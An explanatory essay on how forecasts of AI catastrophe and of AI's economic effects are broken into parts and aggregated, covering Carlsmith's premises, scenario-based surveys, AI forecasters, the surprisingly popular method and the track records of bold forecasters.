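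Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters how likely the same premises were to be true. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), their median estimates were 80 percent for timelines, 90 for incentives, 58 for alignment difficulty, 25 for high-impact failures, 5 for disempowerment and 40 for catastrophe. Their median estimate for all six premises being true was 1 percent.

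Superforecasters reached a lower total than Carlsmith, 1 percent against 5, because they gave the three later premises lower probabilities, by a combined factor of 49. The largest difference was over disempowerment, which Carlsmith thought eight times as likely. Superforecasters gave all three early premises, including that such AI is coming and that it will be hard to align, higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, by a combined factor of 2.

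They also differed by a factor of more than two on the probability that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, a question no experiment on AI systems could settle. Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics, and says he is therefore less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

### Whether the chain distorts the answer

Some reviewers objected that breaking a forecast into a chain of steps biases the overall probability downward. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Soares calls this mistake the multi-stage fallacy. He assigned 85, 95 and 95 percent to the three premises of a shorter chain from Carlsmith's appendix, for an overall probability of 77 percent, and suspected that even this was too low.

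One source of the bias is reluctance to give extreme answers. If six steps should each get 95 percent, the chance of the whole chain is 74 percent. Someone who thinks 95 sounds overconfident and writes 85 each time ends up with 38 percent.

Forecasters may also judge how likely a later step is without fully assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, safeguards would have failed, so disempowerment should seem more likely than it does today. A forecaster who still has today's world in mind will give too low a probability.

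The bias can also run the other way, depending on which outcome the steps lead to. Suppose a forecaster tends to assign about 80 percent to any step that seems likely. Six steps leading to catastrophe then give a 26 percent chance of catastrophe. If the steps are instead six things that must all go right for humanity to be safe, the same habit gives a 26 percent chance of safety. Several reviewers wanted the argument arranged the second way.

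A forecaster can test for the problem by estimating the total directly and comparing it with the product. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer, gave six answers that multiply to 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent. Part of such a gap may be legitimate, because the steps cover only one route to disaster. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, had a product of 30 percent and put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40 percent.

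The superforecasters' results are not necessarily another case, even though their medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2 percent, not 1 percent. The product of a group's medians for each step can differ from the median of its members' totals. Suppose three people give the two steps of a chain 10 and 90 percent, 90 and 10 percent, and 10 and 10 percent. Their totals are 9, 9 and 1 percent, so the median total is 9 percent, but the median for each step is 10 percent, which gives a product of 1 percent.

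People may also attach different meanings to the same premise. Soares says he used his own concept of dangerous AI systems instead of Carlsmith's definition, and that this might explain some of their apparent disagreement. One superforecaster gave separate answers for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged the two sets. The superforecasters as a group gave an 80 percent chance of the systems Carlsmith defines by 2070, but only a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence. The definitions differ, though Carlsmith wonders whether they differ enough to justify that gap.

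People who define a term differently can appear to disagree about a forecast when they don't. Suppose two people both put the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI at 20 percent. One defines advanced AI narrowly, and gives it a 40 percent chance of arriving and a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The other also counts many weaker systems, and puts the same two chances at 80 percent and 25 percent. Their estimates differ by a factor of two on both steps, but they may expect the same future. An analyst should therefore suspect a difference in definitions when someone's estimate is higher than everyone else's on one premise and lower on the next.

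### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Forecasts about AI and the economy combine two questions: how fast AI will improve, and how that improvement will affect the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues separate them by asking for forecasts under different scenarios. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted completed it. Junior and European economists were more willing to take part, so the researchers reweighted the economists' answers.

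The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person by the end of 2030, regardless of how widely people use it. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate scenario 47 percent and the rapid scenario 14 percent.

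Everyone then forecast the economy three times, supposing each scenario in turn, and once with no scenario assumed.

| Economists' median forecast (percent) | No scenario assumed | Slow | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, 2025 to 2029 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2030 | 61 | 61.5 | about 59 |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 55 |
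| Unemployment, 2050 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, which would be strong but below the average of about 4 percent from 1951 to 1973. The AI industry and policy experts expected 5.3 percent. The researchers estimate, from the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios, that rapid progress would take around 10 million Americans out of the labour force by 2050.

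### What divides the economists

To find the source of the disagreement, the researchers extended the variance formula that separates individual uncertainty from disagreement. Let Y be economic growth, I a forecaster chosen at random, and R whether the rapid scenario happens. The variance of Y then has four parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])

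The table gives their sizes for economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030.

| Part of the variance | What it measures | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| E[Var(Y \| R, I)] | Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 |
| E[Var(E[Y \| R, I] \| R)] | Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1 |
| E[Var(E[Y \| R] \| I)] | Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 |
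| Var(E[E[Y \| R] \| I]) | Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3 |

Most of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts comes from uncertainty they share. Their disagreement is almost entirely about how AI of a given ability would affect growth, rather than how fast AI will improve. For other outcomes, too, disagreement about effects is much larger than disagreement about pace. In forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 40 percent of the variance among economists, and disagreement about pace accounts for 0.2 percent. Among the AI experts, the figures are 62 and 0.7 percent.

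The formula doesn't guarantee this result. In an example from the paper's appendix, forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent or 2.4 percent, respectively. Here disagreement about pace accounts for 11 percent of the variance and disagreement about effects for only 3 percent.

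Writing the pace term as D² × Var(q) helps explain the difference. D is the gap between average expected growth with and without rapid progress, and q is the probability each forecaster gives to rapid progress. D is more than 5 points in the example but was only about 1 point among the real economists, so even large differences in q would barely affect their growth forecasts. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median chance forecast slightly higher growth than the rest, but the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

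The method understates disagreement about pace because its formula lumps the slow and moderate scenarios together, and economists differed most over the slow one. The middle half of them gave it a probability between 17 and 60 percent. If that difference affected their growth forecasts, the formula counts the result as disagreement about effects. But median forecast growth was only 0.6 percentage points higher in the moderate scenario than in the slow one, and a rough calculation suggests that separating the two would move only about 1 or 2 percent of the variance from effects to pace. Disagreement about effects would still be several times larger than disagreement about pace.

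The result contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who concluded in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Both conclusions may be right, but about different people. Cunningham also considered forecasts from the AI industry, some far higher than any group's median in the survey. The researchers capped growth at 10 percent when they fitted curves to the answers, and they say their sample may miss the most extreme beliefs about rapid progress.

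The rapid scenario also has no upper limit. An economist who pictures AI just past the threshold and one who pictures AI far beyond it would give different growth forecasts, and the formula would count the difference as a disagreement about economics. The researchers think this effect is small, because forecasters who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

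### Which evidence would help

Economists disagree mainly about AI's effects rather than its pace of progress, so they have less to learn from new benchmark results than from how quickly firms adopt AI, how long adoption takes to raise productivity, and whether people who lose jobs to AI find others. There is already a dispute of this kind over young workers. Researchers have found early-career employment falling in occupations exposed to AI in both the United States and Denmark, but in the Danish data the fall isn't strongly linked to which firms adopted AI. Finding out why would bear directly on the economists' disagreement.

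Neither sort of evidence would make the forecasts precise. Learning today whether the rapid scenario will happen would remove only about 5 percent of the variance in growth to 2030, on average. Learning that it will happen would make economists less sure, raising the standard deviation of their pooled forecast from 1.5 points to 2.

### Catastrophe under two scenarios

LEAP's June 2026 forecasts of catastrophe used similar scenarios. The median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 2 percent under slow progress and 10 percent under rapid progress. Someone who accepted both estimates and went from being certain that progress would be slow to being certain that it would be rapid would multiply their estimate of the overall risk by five.

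That effect is large, but much smaller than the disagreement about existential risk. The middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction in the XPT spanned a factor of almost 50. So the pace of AI progress up to 2030 probably explains less than half of the disagreement, and most of it probably concerns what happens once powerful AI exists, as it did among the superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises. The comparison is rough because the outcomes being forecast differ and some experts must see a wider gap between the scenarios than the medians suggest.

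The effect of the scenario is also smaller for later dates. The median forecast for catastrophe by 2030 is about 12 times higher under rapid progress, while the median for 2100 is five times higher. This makes sense, since progress that is slow until 2030 may speed up later.

Forecasts of less extreme harms depend less on the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how much money Americans will report losing to cybercrime in 2031, and the median expert forecast was $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. In both surveys, though, part of the gap between scenarios may have causes other than AI, such as weaker regulation or more rivalry between countries, which might accompany rapid progress and could raise the risk by themselves.

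### What written reasons add

Comparing people's numerical forecasts can show which step they disagree on, but not why. In the LEAP survey, for instance, experts differed on how much of the total risk of catastrophe comes from AI. Their written reasons suggest that some of this disagreement is about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave it a low share treated other dangers as separate. Two people could therefore expect the same engineered pandemic, but only one of them might count it as a risk from AI.

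The reasons forecasters give can also show that they drew opposite conclusions from the same event. Forecasters in the survey predicted when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Those who expected this soon pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI systems now had dangerous abilities. Others thought such restraint by companies would replace government action.

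For the economists' survey, a language model read the written reasons people gave for their forecasts of growth, productivity, employment and inequality, and listed the main factors they mentioned. The researchers checked the list by hand and adjusted it. A second model then tagged every mention of each factor, and the researchers counted the tags for each group.

Economists who expected capable AI to bring only modest growth most often cited the slow spread of new technology, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. Most of these factors concern the economy rather than the abilities of AI, which supports the statistical result.

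Counts of how often people mention a factor don't show how much it moves their forecasts. Two economists may both write about electrification, but one may lower a growth forecast by a tenth of a point because of it and the other by two points. Carlsmith suspects that much of the disagreement about AI risk has more to do with how much weight people give to familiar considerations than with which considerations they know about. People may also settle on a number first and look for reasons afterwards. Researchers could learn more by asking forecasters how their number would change if a particular reason turned out to be false.

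### A joint statement without numbers

Opponents can also locate a disagreement by listing everything they agree on. Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers, later helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose basing policy on extinction forecasts, instead predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, partly because people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another.

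In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then drafted a statement from his conversations with them, and both sides rewrote it until they were satisfied. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement.

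Two of these work like the scenarios in a survey. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result won't be normal at all. They disagree about whether it will arrive within the decade. The *AI 2027* side thought it more likely than not, and three of its members gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it any time soon.

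This dispute, unlike the economists', seems to be about pace, but Narayanan and Kapoor also don't accept a clean division between what AI can do and what happens when people use it. They think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because the systems would have to learn from the real world, which limits how fast they can improve. The *AI 2027* side thinks automated research could remove most of that limit. Survey scenarios that fix AI's abilities and leave its adoption open therefore assume a distinction that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

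Agreement in words can also hide large differences in probability. Both sides say it is "possible" that AI will match or beat human experts on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but someone who puts the chance at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent could both say that. Both sides also accept that high benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is, but they disagree about how much. Shared expectations can also be wrong. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looked doubtful in 2026, when AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

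The statement covers things that surveys of probabilities usually miss, including policy. Both sides want independent audits of AI developers and protection for whistleblowers, and both think current AI systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure. They can support these measures without agreeing on when strong AGI will arrive.

### Conditional forecasts from AI models

Breaking forecasts into parts takes a lot of work. Asking about six premises under three scenarios would require 18 answers from each person, and many more if the questions covered several dates. AI models can answer that many questions at little cost. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and several companies already sell conditional forecasts.

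The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that combines the forecasts of four leading AI models. In September 2026, the models' median probability for a catastrophe caused by AI was 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100, compared with 2 and 5 percent for LEAP's experts on a similar question. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent.

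The dashboard also links risk to progress. Each model forecasts the top score on an index of AI capabilities six months ahead, then estimates the risk of catastrophe if progress is faster or slower than forecast. When the models were asked to assume a score that they had given only a one in four chance of being exceeded, their estimates of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Repeating this every few months would show whether risk forecasts become more or less sensitive to the pace of progress. Doing the same with a panel of people would be expensive.

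It is unclear whether such forecasts are reliable. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, as though they didn't fully understand what a condition was. Newer models are probably better, but the researchers Alexander spoke to wouldn't say whether these models had reached the level of an average smart person. The researchers expected results from a new benchmark within months.

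Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, whoever makes them. If AI progress turns out to be slow, nobody will learn whether the forecasts for rapid progress were right. Researchers can check immediately that a model's conditional forecasts average out to its unconditional one, but forecasts that pass this check can still be badly wrong. AI progress is especially hard to forecast, too. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

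Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer the question a government cares about. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes because a bad economy helps them win. An AI forecaster could try to separate causation from correlation by working through all of the more than a thousand combinations of ten background conditions, which no human panel would do.

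To test whether this works, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see what the change causes, then compare the result with the AI's prediction. Alexander thinks the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal forecasts might be similar in the game and in reality. But a game has fixed rules, and nobody knows what rules govern the questions Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about most, which were how hard it will be to align advanced AI and whether it could disempower humanity.

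## When a minority forecast carries information

The most extreme of Carlsmith's reviewers had little effect on the group's median. Giving extreme forecasters little weight usually makes sense, but occasionally one of them knows something the rest of the group doesn't.

### The case for the middle

Averaging forecasts works because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose each forecaster's date for an event has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 years. If the errors are independent, the error of the average of n forecasts has a standard deviation of 10/√n years, which is one year for 100 forecasters.

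Another argument for the average doesn't require independence. For any set of forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people forecast 2030, 2034 and 2050, and the event happens in 2040. Their squared errors are 100, 36 and 100, which average about 79. The variance of the forecasts around their mean of 2038 is about 75. The difference, 4, is the squared error of the mean, which is two years off. This relation holds for any set of forecasts, and a variance can't be negative, so the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors. Anyone who prefers a dissenter to the average therefore needs a way to choose the right one before the outcome is clear.

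Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ and each person's errors have variance σ², the variance of the average's error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the errors in individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 years and a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the error in the average of 100 forecasts has a standard deviation of 5.5 years, about the same as for the average of three independent forecasts. Averaging a million forecasts would hardly reduce it further. Forecasters share errors when they read the same papers, extend the same trend lines or copy each other. The American economists who underestimated inflation in the 1970s all erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts didn't help.

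### How people end up in the minority

On a yes-or-no question, a minority position is an answer that fewer than half of the group gives. Dates and probabilities have no natural dividing line, so researchers have to choose which answers count as a minority, such as the most extreme tenth or all those more than 20 percent from the average.

Some people are in the minority because they have private knowledge. An engineer who has seen an unpublished test result may forecast a much earlier date than her colleagues, and they should revise their forecasts toward hers if she shows them the result. Others have the same facts as everyone else but a different model of how the world works, as the sceptics and the concerned participants did in the adversarial collaboration. In that case, an observer has to judge each model by how well it predicts other things.

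People can also land in the minority by accident. If 1,000 people all believe that the most likely date is 2060, but their answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 years, about 23 of them will give a date before 2040. Those 23 have no special knowledge, and most would answer near 2060 if asked again a month later. A dissenter who gives the same answer again isn't necessarily right, though, because people hold on to bad models as firmly as to good ones.

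The weight a dissent deserves depends on how much more often the dissenter disagrees with the majority when it is wrong than when it is right. In the invented cases below, an observer initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the majority is wrong.

| Dissenter | Dissents when the majority is wrong (percent) | Dissents when the majority is right (percent) | Chance that the majority is wrong, given a dissent (percent) |
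|---|---|---|---|
| Has seen strong evidence | 80 | 5 | 64 |
| Has a slightly better model | 60 | 40 | 14 |
| Dissents at random | 50 | 50 | 10 |

Someone who always dissented would catch every one of the majority's mistakes, but an observer would learn nothing from it.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Observers seldom know how often a particular person is right when they dissent. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to identify a well-informed minority without a track record, by asking people a single question and having them predict how others will answer it.

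1. Ask everyone for their answer.
2. Ask everyone to predict what share of the group will give each answer.
3. Average the predictions for each answer.
4. Choose the answer that is more common than people predicted.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is the state's largest city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

| Answer | Actual share (percent) | Average predicted share (percent) | Difference (points) |
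|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65 | 75 | −10 |
| No | 35 | 25 | +10 |

"No" is more common than people predicted, so the method selects it, although almost two-thirds of the group said yes.

The method works here because the two groups make different predictions about how other people will answer. People who believe that Philadelphia is the capital can't see why anyone would disagree, so they predict that nearly everyone will say yes. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know how natural the mistake is, so they expect to be outnumbered.

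Prelec and colleagues prove that no method based only on people's answers and confidence, such as giving confident answers more weight, can always find the correct answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They construct pairs of questions that produce the same pattern of answers and confidence but have different correct answers. In one pair, the questions are whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is not) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

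| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| People who say yes (percent) | 67 | 67 |
| Average confidence of those who say yes (percent) | 67 | 67 |
| Average confidence of those who say no (percent) | 83 | 83 |
| Average prediction of how many will say yes (percent) | 81 | 42 |

The two questions differ only in the last row. For both, 67 percent of people say yes, which is less than people predicted for Philadelphia and more than they predicted for Columbia, so the method gets both right.

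#### What the proof assumes

The proof that the method works assumes two possible worlds, one where the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes and one where it is no. Each person receives a private clue, independently of everyone else's, and everyone knows how common each clue would be in each world. As in Aumann's theorem, people share a common prior and update by Bayes' rule. There are so many people that chance doesn't affect the totals.

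Under these assumptions, an answer gets more votes in the world where it is right than in the world where it is wrong. Call the two shares v and w. Someone who gives the real world a probability of p will predict that the right answer gets a share of

p × v + (1 − p) × w

Unless a person is certain of the right answer, the share of people they predict will give it is always below the actual share. Suppose 40 percent of people would say no if no were right, and 10 percent would say it if no were wrong. If no is right, someone who thinks the two cases equally likely predicts that 25 percent will say no, and someone who is 90 percent sure of the right answer predicts 37 percent. The average prediction is therefore below the actual 40 percent.

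People needn't meet these conditions exactly for the method to work. Prelec and colleagues show that it picks the same answer if people base their predictions only on the world they think more likely. People who find the prediction too hard and say 50 percent push the result toward the majority's answer but don't reverse the direction of the correction.

#### How well it worked

The researchers tried the method on 490 yes-or-no items. Students answered questions about state capitals, online workers took a general knowledge quiz, 25 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and students estimated the prices of modern artworks. The method made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 36 percent fewer errors than a majority vote, 24 percent fewer than a vote weighted by confidence, and 22 percent fewer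 than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though this last difference could easily be due to chance.

The improvement was largest for state capitals, where errors fell by 48 percent. Those questions suited the method unusually well because each named the state's largest city, and anyone who knew the capital could guess the mistake others would make. On the general knowledge quiz, errors fell by only 14 percent. For 81 percent of the quiz questions, the average prediction was between 40 and 60 percent, so the method had few chances to differ from the majority.

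The art pricing is the closest to expert forecasting. Most artworks are cheap, so a professional who doesn't recognise a piece will sensibly guess low. But when a whole panel does this, a majority vote counts the same general knowledge once for every member. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of pricing it above $30,000, while the majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. The surprisingly popular method lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 percent to about 25 percent. A median forecast of a disaster may have the same weakness if every forecaster starts from the observation that such disasters are rare.

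#### Questions whose answer nobody knows

Some people in the crowd knew the capital of Pennsylvania, but nobody yet knows whether AI will be able to do every job by 2060. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the answer best supported by the available evidence may be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading. They suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence". For a long-range forecast, then, the method can at best find the answer best supported by what people know today.

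Even that requires respondents to know roughly how experts would vote in each possible world. Respondents can easily imagine what people would say if Philadelphia were the capital, but it is much harder to estimate what share of today's researchers would expect full automation by 2060 if it were going to happen. The proof also assumes a common prior, which the two sides in the adversarial collaboration clearly lacked.

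Respondents may also have outdated beliefs about their colleagues' views. Suppose the share of researchers who expect some milestone before 2040 has risen from 20 to 35 percent in a year, but most respondents remember last year's survey and predict 20 percent. The early date will then be surprisingly popular, whether the rise came from good evidence or from fashion. In a field where opinion changes quickly, the method could favour whichever view has recently gained supporters.

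Respondents can also cheat by predicting a dishonestly low share for the answer they want to win. To guard against this, Prelec and colleagues recommend the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring system that rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

A survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, shows how far off such predictions can be. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release, and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then predicted what percentage of their colleagues would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20 to 80–100 percent. The results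 cover 327 people who had written at least two recent papers for the field's main conferences and journals, about 5 percent of all such researchers.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed (percent) | Average prediction (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for any important NLP problem | 17 | 47 |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25 | 47 |
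| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50 | 36 |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51 | 49 |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82 | 53 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88 | 65 |

Researchers made their largest error about scaling. They thought their field was evenly divided on whether existing techniques plus more computing power and data would be enough, but only about one in six thought they would be. They predicted their colleagues' views on some other controversies well. Fifty-eight percent agreed that artificial general intelligence should be a priority for the field, and researchers had predicted a similar split.

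Some of these errors may come from the format. Someone with no idea what colleagues think will probably choose the middle range, which pulls the average toward 50 percent and makes any lopsided opinion look misjudged. Four rows in the table fit this pattern. But guessing the middle range can't explain why people predicted 36 percent agreement about explainable models when the true figure was 50. It also can't explain the predictions for the statement that some important problems will require representations of language structure based on linguistic theory. Half agreed with that statement, and the average prediction was at least 12 points too low.

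Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of the latest large models gave a misleading impression of what researchers thought. Twitter is a likely source, since 76 percent of respondents at least followed it. Respondents' predictions of others' answers about linguistic structure and related questions were closer to men's answers than to women's. On structure, 65 percent of women agreed, compared with 42 percent of men. An opinion can therefore be surprisingly popular because its supporters are less visible, even if they are no better informed.

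On the statement about linguistic structure, the surprisingly popular method would have chosen "yes, it will be necessary". That answer looks doubtful now that language models have advanced enormously for several years without such structure. That is a reason for caution about the method, although one question is a small test.

The sample was also unrepresentative, with 73 percent of respondents from academia and 58 percent from the United States, but that can't fully explain the prediction errors. Respondents in industry were less likely than academics to agree that the field should draw more on other disciplines, yet 68 percent of them still agreed, well above the 53 percent that respondents predicted. Greater confidence didn't indicate greater accuracy either. The few people who were completely confident in their predictions missed by 21 points on average, slightly more than any other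 group.

These results also show that people can be wrong about whether they are in a minority. Of those who predicted how many colleagues wanted more work with other disciplines, only 11 percent chose the correct range, which was the highest. A young researcher who keeps quiet about such a view for fear of being outnumbered might share it with four-fifths of the field.

### Bold forecasters in other fields

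Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that foreseeing an event almost everyone else missed may be a sign of poor judgement, even though people usually judge minority forecasters by past success and are especially impressed by this kind. They derived this claim from a model of forecasting and found support for it in two laboratory experiments and in three years of economists' interest rate and inflation forecasts collected by the *Wall Street Journal*.

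*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes, six, also had the worst overall record, with forecasts that were off by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others. Sung Won Sohn was one of the few forecasters to foresee a bout of high inflation. He attributed his forecast to a visit to a Californian manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

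A critic on the blog Daily Speculations objects that the result is partly an artefact. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20 percent above or below the average prediction. They found a correlation of 0.53 between how often people made such forecasts when the outcome was also extreme and how large their overall errors were. Someone who makes many extreme forecasts will naturally have both more hits and larger errors. The critic is right about the arithmetic, but the same arithmetic is why a hit is weak evidence. The invented forecasters below each had 100 chances to predict an extreme event, which happened ten times.

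| | Cautious forecaster | Reckless forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Times they predicted the event | 5 | 50 |
| Correct predictions of the event | 4 | 7 |
| False alarms | 1 | 43 |
| Events they missed | 6 | 3 |
| Share of their predictions that came true (percent) | 80 | 14 |

The reckless forecaster called more of the events, seven out of ten, but the cautious forecaster's warnings are far more informative because most of them come true. Denrell and Fang's result is a good reason not to trust people for having called one or two big events, though it doesn't show that every bold forecast is bad.

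Checking forecasts only after a disaster produces the same illusion. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part. Another, called the extremist, also knew it but always added 2.5. A third knew nothing about the individual cases and always forecast the overall average.

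| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always forecasts the overall average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Those outcomes were so large mostly because noise pushed them upward, and the extremist's exaggeration happened to match. Lerch and colleagues point out that this illusion of skill disappears if analysts group cases by forecast instead of outcome, taking every prediction of disaster and checking how many disasters followed.

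#### Company analysts

Among stock market analysts, by contrast, Clement and Tse (2005) found in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* that bold forecasts of company earnings were more accurate than herding ones. They called a new forecast bold if it was above both the analyst's own previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and called all other forecasts herding. For example, if an analyst had forecast earnings of $2.10 a share and the consensus was $2.00, a new forecast of $2.12 would be bold and one of $2.04 would be herding.

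Analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage, and less likely if they covered many industries. Clement and Tse conclude that bold forecasts contain more of what analysts have found out for themselves. But Choi (2021), in *Local versus foreign analysts' forecast accuracy*, cites three studies in which herding seems to have improved forecasts. An analyst whose colleagues know more can benefit from copying them, even if the group as a whole learns less.

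#### Experts with one big theory

From the 1980s onward, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and compared them with what happened. He distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, from "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and doubt all of them. The hedgehogs gave more extreme probabilities and were less accurate, especially on long-range questions in their own field. A Slate Star Codex blog post reviewing one of Tetlock's later books describes good forecasters as people who ask what could be wrong with their beliefs instead of how to prove them right.

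A forecaster whose theory explains everything has little reason to change a forecast when the facts change. But confidence and disagreement are separate, and a fox, who draws on many ideas instead of one theory, can also hold a minority view. Someone who gives a 15 percent chance to an event that everyone else puts at 1 percent disagrees sharply with them but still thinks the event is unlikely.

#### What made each forecast bold

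Considering why each forecaster departed from the consensus helps reconcile these findings. An analyst who follows a few companies closely can learn things others haven't noticed, and finds out within months whether the forecast was right. Economists predicting national inflation mostly work from the same published statistics, so a forecast far from everyone else's is more likely to come from temperament or a hunch. Tetlock's hedgehogs departed from the evidence because of a theory they already held.

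The studies also set different thresholds for boldness. Clement and Tse counted a forecast as bold even if it was only two cents beyond the analyst's previous one, while Denrell and Fang required it to be 20 percent away from the average. A small departure can reflect a modest piece of new information, but a large one requires either remarkable information or a willingness to ignore what everyone else knows.

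Unusual forecasts can be too extreme even when they are group averages. Halperin and Mazlish examined average economic forecasts from 89 countries and found that unusually high ones tended to be too high and unusually low ones too low, however far ahead people were forecasting. Average forecasts aren't minority forecasts, but the result suggests adjusting any surprising forecast partway toward normal.

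By these standards, an employee of an AI company who has tried an unreleased model may have good reason to make a bold forecast about next year. The same experience is much weaker support for a bold forecast about 2060, because that forecast depends mostly on a theory of how AI will develop.

### A dissent that proved right

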